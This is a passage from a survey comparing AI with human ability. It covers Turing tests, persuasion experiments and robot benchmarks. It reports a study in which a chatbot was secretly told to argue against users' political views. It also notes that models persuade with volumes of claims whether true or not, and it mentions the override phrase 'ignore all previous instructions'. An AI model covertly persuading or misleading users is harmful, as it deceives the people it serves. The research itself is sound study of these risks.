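Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games with the persona and 36% without it. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so, since they needed a person to tell them.

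A machine can seem more human than a real person because judges compare each partner with their own idea of what people and machines are like. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Unlike GPT-4.5, the human players weren't told to act like a slangy 19-year-old. They might have done as well if they had been. The 73% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was better at conversation than the people it beat.

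The Turing test doesn't measure knowledge. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a partner was human, so a model has to avoid showing much of what it can do. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either.

In the 15-minute games, the judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages but still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMa. LLaMa's share in the online group fell from 65% to 56%, a difference that could easily be luck. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5's lower score may reflect the change of model as much as the extra time.

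A wider study suggests that the judges are part of the explanation. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 short tests on 37 AI systems, with tasks including conversation, word association and describing pictures. The systems came close to passing as human, but simple AI judges told them apart from people better than human judges did. How well a system imitated people was also largely unrelated to its scores on ordinary benchmarks.

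Jones and Bergen's judges had no training and no reward for correct answers. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the online group, perhaps because they could ask about local details such as lunch spots on campus. A friend or relative could ask about much more. The experiments show that a model with good instructions can pass for a human stranger in a typed chat for 15 minutes, which is long enough to carry out a scam or handle a customer complaint. Whether this is also evidence of intelligence is a separate question.

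### Persuasion in open debate

In most conversations, changing someone's mind is a more useful goal than passing for human, and researchers can measure how well both humans and AI do it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, each participant chatted by text with a partner who argued for one of ten positions on British policy, usually for about 14 minutes. The partner was either a person or one of several leading models, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. Participants rated their agreement with the position on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

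The human persuaders included world championship debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, and the debaters moved them 6.0 points less. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinions 5.9 points less than the AI did.

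Much of this lead came from speed. The models sent 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' pace and length, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that, sentence for sentence, AI doesn't argue much better than a good debater but fits in more sentences. This helps in a chat window, but the advantage should shrink in speech, because people can't listen as fast as the models can write.

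Claims did not need to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect, and manipulation as deceiving them. Someone who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes can't inspect many of them, so the two are hard to distinguish here.

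The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, an increase over three times as large. That ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

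Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

These results count against the idea that AI is good only at work a computer can check. They are also fairly new. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people. By March 2026, leading models had outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 participants (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). But the comparisons still cover a limited range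 of human persuasion. Canvassers and debaters usually speak aloud, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople or negotiators, or people the listener already trusts, might do better.

### Persuasion in everyday use

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and voice, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and paid them to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

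For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot followed an instruction to argue secretly against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single chat in which a bot openly argued against their view. The outcome was the average answer to three five-point questions about basic income.

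Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open chat moved it by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the effect on the three-question average was barely significant.

The likely explanation is that the chatbot seldom got a chance to argue. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings.

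But rarity explains only part of the gap. The secret instruction raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If a hidden argument had worked as well as an open chat, the overall effect would have been about

$$0.51 \times 0.36 \approx 0.18$$

standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so the hidden arguments must also have been much weaker. They were certainly shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open chat. Repetition didn't help much either. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but they changed their minds no more.

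Although this campaign was mild, users in the secret group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and somewhat less willing to keep using it.

Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not carried over to the real world, and expects a similar gap on other tasks that are hard to grade. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests a narrower explanation, that models can argue well but have little influence because people rarely ask them to. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

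The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a colleague dropping hints over eight weeks would have been more persuasive. The researchers also told the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once in a relevant session, whereas a person with the same goal could choose when to press the point.

### Voices, faces and groups

Typed chat removes most of the cues people use to understand each other, such as tone of voice, facial expressions and pauses. Models did much worse when researchers restored some of these cues. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran a Turing test on spoken conversation with nine systems and 28 people. They collected 2,968 judgments, and no system passed.

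*Human or Machine?* reports a wide gap between people and conversational AI systems. Judges took real speakers for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They took the best system in English, Kimi-K1.5, for human 31% of the time, and the best in Chinese, GPT-4o, 23% of the time. Skill in one language didn't guarantee skill in another, even though English and Chinese both have enormous amounts of text. Claude Sonnet 4 passed for human 23% of the time in English and never in Chinese. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may well be smaller now.

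*AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (from the Chinese news outlet 上观新闻, October 2026) reported a test of one-minute video calls by the American company Tavus. Of 54 people, 26 (48%) took its new system for a real person, compared with 2.4% for its previous system. The improvement is large, even with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way for a sample of 54. Whether 48% is a pass depends on how often the same people would have accepted a real caller. If they were like the judges in the spoken test, they would have done so 70% to 87% of the time.

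An AI could also look and sound human without noticing that the other person is upset. It could do well in a one-minute call by smiling at the right moments, yet miss that a customer who says "fine" is furious. Both tests measure how human the AI seems, and only indirectly how well it reads other people.

People talking in the same room can also use gestures, distance and objects they can point at. *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a test in which a judge spends one minute with a robot and decides whether it is acting on its own or a person is controlling it remotely. The test sensibly separates the robot's reactions from its appearance. But it sets a lower standard than face-to-face conversation between people, because a person controlling a robot also loses most of their own expressions and gestures.

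Talking in a group takes different skills from talking to one person. At a dinner for six, a guest has to notice whom a remark is meant for, when to speak, and when two others would rather be left to talk. In Jones and Bergen's games, the judge talked to each partner in a separate chat that the other partner couldn't see. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) argues that the classic test captures only a small part of natural conversation, and describes a version with several AIs and several people. An AI that does well with one stranger may do badly at the dinner if it answers every remark immediately and at length.

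### Misunderstandings and relationships

People often misunderstand each other and mostly fix it without noticing. If one person says "the blue one" and the other reaches for the wrong cup, a glance corrects the mistake. In a long typed exchange, a model has to detect a misunderstanding from the words alone, perhaps twenty messages after it began.

The main tests barely measure this. Strangers chatting for fifteen minutes have little shared history for a model to get wrong, and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve no communication with the client. The reasons that Jones and Bergen's judges gave hint at a remaining difference between models and people. Verdicts based on how a partner handled questions, such as always asking one back, were among the most accurate, which suggests that judges could still recognise models by how they managed a conversation, though not by their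 vocabulary.

Velez and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on longer contact. Over the first four weeks, before any secret persuasion, users' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. That is a small change for a month of regular use, and the users were paid to come back.

The same study shows that a chatbot's side of a relationship can be moved to another chatbot. People who already used another AI were asked to have it write a handoff document, which gave the new chatbot what the old one had recorded about their preferences. People can't transfer a friendship this way. The new chatbot knows only what is in the document, like a new doctor who learns a patient's diagnoses and drugs from a file. The old doctor may also remember how the patient behaved the last time they were hiding bad news.

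## How far robots lag behind people in physical tasks

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but were nowhere near a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. People now call this Moravec's paradox, and it still describes machines fairly well. In November 2026, a mathematician used language models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. That same month, a leading contest for simulated household robots announced its winner, which had fully completed 48% of its attempts at chores such as turning on a radio or cooking a meal. Developers had 200 examples of each chore to train their robots on. An ordinary adult could do nearly all of these chores without any examples.

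Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people still find it hard, although it may not be hard in itself. This explains well why people misjudge which tasks are difficult, but it is less useful for predicting which physical skills machines will learn first. That seems to depend more on how easily a machine can practise a skill than on how long ago the skill evolved. Animals could run long before any of them had hands, so running should be the harder skill to reproduce, yet robots now run faster than people and still struggle to insert a plug.

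### How a robot policy works

π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, shows how a vision-language-action model turns an instruction into movement. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply images of the present moment and the last few seconds. Sensors report the position of every joint.
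2. A network with about 4 billion weights, which has already learned from images and text, processes all this together with an instruction, such as "peel vegetables", and the next step, such as "pick up the peeler".
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses the result to produce a chunk of 50 movement commands. Most of the robots follow 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands. The model then looks at new images and produces another chunk.

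The model therefore revises its movements two or three times a second. It never writes out a full plan for peeling a carrot.

Most of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arms remotely while a computer records the images and the commands. Developers then adjust the model's weights until it produces similar commands when it gets similar images.

Simply averaging the examples would be a bad way to do this. If half the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would knock it over. Many models avoid this with a method called flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a demonstrated movement $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns to calculate the difference between the two. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, write the error that training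 reduces as

$$\left\lVert\, v_\theta\big(t\epsilon + (1-t)a,\; t \mid o\big) - (\epsilon - a) \,\right\rVert^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's answer, $o$ is what the robot observes, and $t$ is the share of noise in the mixture. Suppose an operator turned a joint by 10 degrees and the noise happens to be 4. With equal shares of each, the network receives 7 and should answer $4 - 10 = -6$. When the robot is working, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's answers in a few small steps, which takes it from 4 to $4 - (-6) = 10$. Different noise can lead to a different complete movement, so the arm passes the cup on one side or the other.

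### Why physical tasks are hard

Robots have far less data to learn from than language models do. Someone reading day and night would need roughly 100,000 years to finish the text used to train a large language model, and the roboticist Ken Goldberg has called the difference a "100,000-year data gap". The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one of the larger collections of openly available robot data, which totals about 38,100 hours, or a little over four years.

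Even that figure counts some video repeatedly. About 24,800 of those hours come from 1,933 hours of video of people using their hands. Software replaced the human arms in each video with the arms of up to 15 different robots. Recordings of robots make up about 11,400 hours, of which more than 3,600 come from simulation. Without the repeats, the collection contains about a year and a half of footage.

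Recordings from different robots are also hard to combine, because a long arm and a short one need different joint angles to reach the same cup. Text avoids this problem, since a sentence means the same on any computer. The Qwen Team warns that adding data from many robots can make a model worse unless developers first convert the movements into a common form.

Videos of people are easier to collect, but they leave out touch and force. A film of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard they grip the lid, and their fingers often hide where they are touching it. People also work faster than teleoperated robots, so the Qwen Team had to slow its videos of people by factors of about 1.7 to 4 to match the robot recordings.

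Small errors then add up over a long task. If a chore takes 100 steps and each one independently goes right 99% of the time, the robot completes it in only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

of attempts. Reaching 90% would require each step to go right 99.9% of the time.

People make mistakes too, but they usually notice and try again. A robot that repaired half of its errors would complete the same chore about 61% of the time, since $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$. But operators tend to record smooth performances. Larchenko and colleagues found almost no recoveries in their training examples, and a single failed grasp ended many of the robot's attempts. After a failure, the robot is in a situation unlike any in its training data, so it is probably more likely to make another mistake. Generating examples of recovery for one task, turning on a radio, raised the success rate of a model trained for that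 task from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. Writing such examples for every task took too long.

### Household chores in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest based on a Stanford benchmark, tests long chores of this kind. In 2026 it had 100 chores in seven simulated scenes. The simulated robot has wheels, a bending torso and two arms with simple grippers. The contest included 20,000 examples, lasting 1,950 hours in total, of people doing the chores by controlling the robot remotely. These operators took about six minutes per example on average. A policy, the program that controls the robot, is allowed one and a half times the operators' average time for each task.

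The contest ranks entries by a partial-completion score, or Q-score. Each chore has a list of conditions that should hold at the end, and the score is the share that the robot meets. If a chore has several acceptable outcomes, the score is based on the one the robot came closest to, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. For example, if a chore requires four books on a shelf and a lamp switched off, a robot that shelves three books and leaves the lamp on scores $3/5 = 0.6$. A robot gets no credit for partly meeting a condition, such as nearly attaching a camera to its tripod.

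*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the official results on chores set up in ways the teams had not seen.

| Year and place | Team | Tasks | Partial-completion score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | Robot Learning Collective | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026, first | The North Star | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, second | IF1001 | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
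| 2026, third | Cyber | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |

Easier chores don't explain the improvement. In its own tests, the runner-up, IF1001, scored 0.588 on the 50 tasks from 2025, more than twice the previous winner's score, despite a shorter time limit. It scored 0.639 on the 50 new ones. The 2026 winner's failed attempts were often partly successful. The two figures in its row imply that these attempts met about 39% of their conditions on average.

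The North Star, a Huawei team, came fourth in 2025 with a score of 0.12. 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how it later won. AI coding agents wrote programs for controlling the robot, ran them on practice versions of the chores, and studied the logs and videos to find what went wrong. They then revised the programs and kept the changes that worked, sometimes with corrections from people. During the test, the system chose between these programs and a vision-language-action model, depending on the chore. Language models can also control the robot themselves, which Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests in simulation. On 14 BEHAVIOR tasks, GPT-6 Astra raised Larchenko and colleagues' score from 0.108 to 0.639.

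These results show more about how well robots do familiar chores than about how many kinds of chore they can do. IF1001 trained extra sets of weights for 17 groups of tasks and chose settings task by task. Without these steps, its model fully completed 21.3% of attempts in the team's own tests, about half the final rate. Larchenko and colleagues' model receives a code for one of the 100 tasks instead of reading instructions, so there is no way to ask it to do any other task. An adult who can put away groceries can also pack a suitcase without needing 200 examples.

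Performance varies widely even among familiar chores. Larchenko and colleagues' policy scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight. Some of the failures look like a lack of reliability. When IF1001 took the best result for each version of each task from all its earlier tests, the completion rate rose from 41% to 79.5%. Selecting the best results afterwards exaggerates the system's ability, since luck alone would raise the figure. But the increase suggests that versions of this system can do many of the chores sometimes and few of them every time. Reliability matters a lot in a household, where a robot that loads the dishwasher correctly on only two days out of five would be a nuisance.

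### Real arms and simulated fingers

A simulator leaves out much of what makes real kitchens difficult, such as a sticky drawer or a worn gripper. RoboChallenge therefore runs Table30, a set of 30 tabletop tasks, on real robots. In June 2026 the Qwen Team's model took first place on the generalist track, for models that handle many tasks rather than specialising in one. It had a success rate of 45%, about a fifth higher than the previous best. This is close to the BEHAVIOR winner's 48%, but the Table30 robots stay at one table and don't have to find their way around a house.

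The Qwen Team also doubts that most published robot scores measure broad ability. On standard tests, models that had seen little robot data beforehand often do as well as models that had seen a lot. The team thinks this is because the tests closely resemble the examples supplied for training, and it reports that performance falls sharply when the setting changes.

Nearly all the robots so far have two-pronged grippers. Human hands are much more versatile, but a five-fingered robot hand is much harder to control than a gripper. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested six policies on 30 tasks in *Evo-DexBench*, using simulated hands with fingers and touch sensors. They grouped the tasks into six families by type of movement. A policy might learn to turn several kinds of knob from 50 examples each, then have to turn a dishwasher knob after seeing only eight examples.

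The best policy, an older Physical Intelligence model called π0.5, succeeded in 24.4% of attempts across all the tasks. It did better at turning things, succeeding in 59.8% of attempts on the tasks that had many examples. It succeeded in only 1% of attempts at tasks with several stages, such as assembling a sandwich, and 3% of attempts at fitting parts together. It completed some of the stages much more often, so here too it usually failed partway through a series of steps.

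On the six tasks with only eight examples, π0.5 succeeded 12.3% of the time. A much simpler policy without π0.5's general training did slightly better, at 14.7%, and no policy exceeded 15%. Training on other robots seems to have helped π0.5 little with unfamiliar finger movements. Broad training may still be useful for hands, because π0.5 dates from 2025 and robots with fingers are still rare in the data. A person who has turned a few knobs, by contrast, can turn the one on a new dishwasher at the first attempt.

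### π0.7 and unfamiliar tasks

π0.7 gives better evidence that a robot can go beyond its examples. Physical Intelligence asked it to put a sweet potato in an air fryer and cook it. The company had never recorded a robot doing this, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from elsewhere. Giving the model the whole job in one instruction would not have worked, since it has many stages and can take up to five minutes.

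A person therefore coached the model in words, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". It could follow these because it had practised picking up and opening many other things. It did much better with coaching than earlier models, and better still when a second network generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

Coaching divided an unfamiliar job into parts that were familiar enough, without teaching the robot any new movements. The researchers then used the coach's instructions to train a model that gives the next instruction by itself. With this model, the robot did about as well on five unfamiliar tasks as it had with a human coach, and nobody had to record any new arm movements. Coaching wouldn't help with a job that requires a new movement, such as tying a knot, if the robot had never practised anything similar.

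The model can also follow instructions that contradict patterns in its training data. In that data, robots clearing a table always put the rubbish in the bin and the dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, earlier models mostly kept sorting the usual way, whereas π0.7 often followed the instruction.

In another test, π0.7 had to fold shirts with a robot that appeared in none of its laundry-folding examples. Nearly all those examples came from small, light arms, while the new robot had longer, heavier arms mounted at the sides of the table. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also folding with that robot for the first time. π0.7 also adapted its movements to the new robot. Operators of the small robot usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which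 suits the larger arms better.

Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. They say that with so much varied data, it is hard to be sure that any task is new. The model can do a wider range of tasks than a policy limited to a fixed list, but it is much less dependable than a person, who rarely fails to fold a shirt.

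### Running, boxing and driving

Robots do far better at a few narrow physical skills. In April 2025, the fastest humanoid in a half marathon in Beijing took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any person has run the distance. At a boxing tournament in Hangzhou in May 2025, humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree punched, kicked and got up again after falling.

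Running suits training in simulation, because a simulated robot can fall millions of times without breaking and developers can easily measure how far it got. A running robot also touches only the ground, which is hard and mostly flat. Simulating a shirt is much more difficult, because cloth bends in countless ways and every fold changes how it will move next. The boxing robots kept their own balance, but people outside the ring told them when to punch.

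Driving is a more impressive case because the car has to respond to unpredictable people. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. By the company's own comparison, they were in about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Most adults can drive, but these cars now seem to do it better than the average person, at least in the cities where they operate.

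A self-driving car has a great advantage over a kitchen robot because its job is to avoid touching things. It controls little more than its speed and direction, and a driving policy can learn a lot from cameras alone. A robot that washes dishes has to handle everything with the right force while coordinating more than a dozen joints, so success at driving is weak evidence that dishwashing is nearly solved. One person can also run a race, drive home and fold the laundry, whereas the robots that do these tasks are separate machines that can't do each other's jobs.

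### Humanoid robots at work

Forecasts of household robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

Companies have started to make humanoid robots in large numbers. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025, most of them from Chinese makers. But sales figures don't measure what the robots can do, and many of the early ones went to laboratories, schools and shows.

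The best-documented factory jobs for humanoid robots are narrow. During 2025, humanoids made by the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The work was useful, but it was one task repeated in one place with parts of known shapes, and conventional factory robots without legs do similar work. Homes vary more, and robot makers have relied more on people there. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators handle chores the robot couldn't yet do by itself. Those chores count as abilities of the service but not of the robot's own control software.

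As of December 2026, progress in robotics is still uneven. Bhamidipaty and colleagues write that specialised robots already manufacture goods, carry passengers and patrol battlefields, whereas AI for general physical work has only begun to show promise. They expect household robots to come, but not soon. The test results seem to support this view. A factory can arrange its parts so that the robot sees the same thing every time, and it can pay someone to deal with the failures. A household robot that needs watching all day would save a family little effort.

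### Whether more data will close the gap

Many roboticists expect physical skill to improve as language ability did, through bigger models and much more data. Decent evidence supports this. Larchenko and colleagues entered an improved version of their 2025 winner in the 2026 contest. It had trained for longer and on twice as many tasks, and its score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. They had also fixed bugs and changed the model, so the gain can't be attributed to training alone. In simulated tests of humanoids, the Symbiosis Robotics Team's *HUMANO* (2026) also found that policies keep improving as the number of examples grows, although one policy for many tasks remains harder to train than one for a single task.

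Two experiments with π0.7 are more informative because they changed only the data. In the first, the researchers ranked their laundry recordings by quality and trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Models without information about quality could get worse as poorer recordings were added. Models given labels for speed, quality and mistakes kept improving, presumably because they could learn from a clumsy fold without imitating it. In the second experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Adding recordings of different chores therefore probably helps more than adding the same number of hours of shirt folding.

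Sceptics doubt that robotics can advance the way language models did. In Cheng's *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*, Luo Jianlan, chief scientist at the Chinese robot maker Agibot, says that robots won't make a leap like ChatGPT's by imitating language models. The article names data standards and real-world deployment as the main remaining barriers. In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, the text of a May 2026 talk, jimchris accepts that recent progress makes the bet on large-scale training reasonable, but argues that robots will have to learn mainly from their own experience.

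The time needed to close the data gap depends heavily on how many robots are collecting data. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) cites a report by the company Dyna Robotics on training with a million hours of data, or about 114 years. That is just over a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years, which equal 876 million hours. A thousand robots recording eight hours a day would need 300 years to collect that much data, while a hundred thousand robots would need three years. But few customers will buy that many robots if they fail at half their chores. Goldberg proposes first using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for some paid job, then letting them collect data while they do it. Waymo's cars gathered experience in much the same way.

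The BEHAVIOR results suggest that a shortage of robot data is not the only thing holding robots back. Teams had 200 examples of each task in both years, yet the best completion rate rose from 12% to 48%. The winner achieved this partly by having AI agents write and test programs. The runner-up started from Cosmos 3, a model already trained on large amounts of video to predict what a camera will see next. Its success is evidence that more data helps, but that data was general video of the world rather than more hours of teleoperation.

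More video won't give robots a sense of touch. A model could watch every cooking programme ever made without learning how hard to hold an egg. Robots may be able to learn this from sensors in their fingers, but their hands would have to survive a great deal of practice, and building such hands is an engineering problem that more data doesn't solve.

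## Whether physical skill should count as part of general ability

If physical skill counts as part of general ability, robots' trouble with household chores is a large gap in AI's range; otherwise, it is irrelevant to the comparison. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, but researchers can test one part of it by having a person control the same robot to see whether it does the chores better.

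### The argument over bodies

Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI is already generally intelligent, hold that intelligence does not depend on motor ability. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking could barely move for most of his career, yet nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also give the hypothetical examples of an alien known only from its radio messages and a brain kept alive in a vat. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly leave motor skill and touch out of their checklist because they want to measure a system's mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

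These examples show that something can be intelligent without moving, but not that moving takes no intelligence or that a count of abilities should ignore physical tasks. Hawking couldn't make a cup of coffee, so in that respect he could do less than most people. But his illness attacked the nerve cells that carry commands to the muscles, which is different from not knowing what commands to send. The brain in the vat would presumably learn to use a good robot arm if someone connected it to one. Experiments can test whether a language model could do the same.

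Physical skill is also hard to separate from mental ability. When a person picks up a cup, the brain has to judge the distance, choose a grip and notice if the cup starts to slip. The cerebellum, which coordinates movement, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons. The checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues includes a test of moving a mouse pointer, which is a motor skill when a person does it.

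The best-known proposal that counts physical skill is Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It must find the coffee, a mug and some water, and work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker. Much of this takes knowledge and observation more than dexterity. A paralysed person could direct a helper through the whole job by voice, and a chatbot with access to the helper's phone camera could probably do the same. A robot that fails may therefore lack either the knowledge or the physical skill to act on it, and the result alone doesn't show which.

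Goldfeder and colleagues object that definitions restricted to "cognitive tasks" leave out locomotion, one of the things people are best at. A related objection is that anyone who defines AGI by human abilities can't then drop one of them. This is a fair objection to the wording, since a claim about mental tasks should say that it covers only those. But it is still reasonable to measure mental abilities separately, just as it is reasonable for a maths exam to leave out French.

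### The same robot with a person in control

A robot can fail because its arms and grippers aren't up to the job or because its policy controls them badly. Failures of the first kind are weak evidence about AI. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that provides good evidence on this. It has 42 simulated and 18 real tasks for two-armed robots, such as stacking bowls, plugging in a charger and capping a pen. Expert teleoperators attempted the same tasks as the robot policies.

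In simulation, three experts using virtual-reality equipment succeeded in 76.0% of attempts, while the best of 30 policies succeeded in 8.8% under the same time limits and success criteria. On the real robots, the experts succeeded every time, and the best of ten policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts.

The real arms and grippers were therefore good enough for every task, but the cameras may not have been. Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* that a human operator typically watches the scene from their own position, not through the robot's cameras. Some policies may have failed because the cameras didn't capture what the operators could see.

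Other failures clearly had nothing to do with hardware. When a task required putting a key in a lock, many policies failed to line up the key but made the insertion movement anyway. The leading policy in simulation earned 22.0 points out of 100 for partial progress on one group of tasks, but only 1.6 when the objects, background, lighting and clutter changed.

Each expert had more than 1,000 hours of practice controlling simulated robots, or more than 1,500 hours with real ones, and had helped record the examples used for training. Beginners would presumably do much worse, so 76% is a poor estimate of what most people could do with these robots. It is still good evidence that the hardware is capable of the tasks, because showing that only requires somebody to do them.

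Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested only the policies they could obtain and train, and companies may have better ones. Public scores have risen quickly since July. The best trained policy had reached 19.3% in simulation by September, and Cai and colleagues list one at 29.6% in October, which is still well under half the experts' rate.

### Whether a language model's knowledge carries over

A language model contains information about what a mug is for and what order to do things in. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in controlling a robot in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. They had general models control the simulated RoboDojo robot with no extra training. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of the arms, then output a point in space for a gripper to move to. Ordinary software calculated the joint angles.

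GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard at the time. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9%. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with DM0.5, the best of those policies, and with the human experts.

| Type of simulated task | Human experts | DM0.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes and objects | 87.8% | 11.0% | 30.5% |
| Precision | 64.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
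| Many steps | 74.3% | 19.5% | 8.3% |
| Memory | 74.3% | 47.4% | 38.7% |
| Goals absent from the training examples | 79.8% | 2.1% | 31.0% |
| **Average** | **76.0%** | **19.3%** | **22.5%** |

GPT-6 Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies didn't have. But the policies had about 100 recorded examples of most of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra had none.

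GPT-6 Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the request. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task that involved solving an equation, which no publicly available policy ever completed. But it never completed the noughts and crosses task, although it knows the rules. One trained policy succeeded at that task 58.7% of the time. In a mahjong task, GPT-6 Astra failed all 50 attempts, though it identified the correct tile in at least one. The best trained policy succeeded in 90%.

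Its knowledge therefore seems to carry over to deciding what to do, but much less to doing it precisely. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 also knew a great deal and could hardly do anything with the arms. The experiment doesn't show what changed between the two models. It could be better vision, better spatial reasoning or training data that included robots.

### Notes, supervision and extra time

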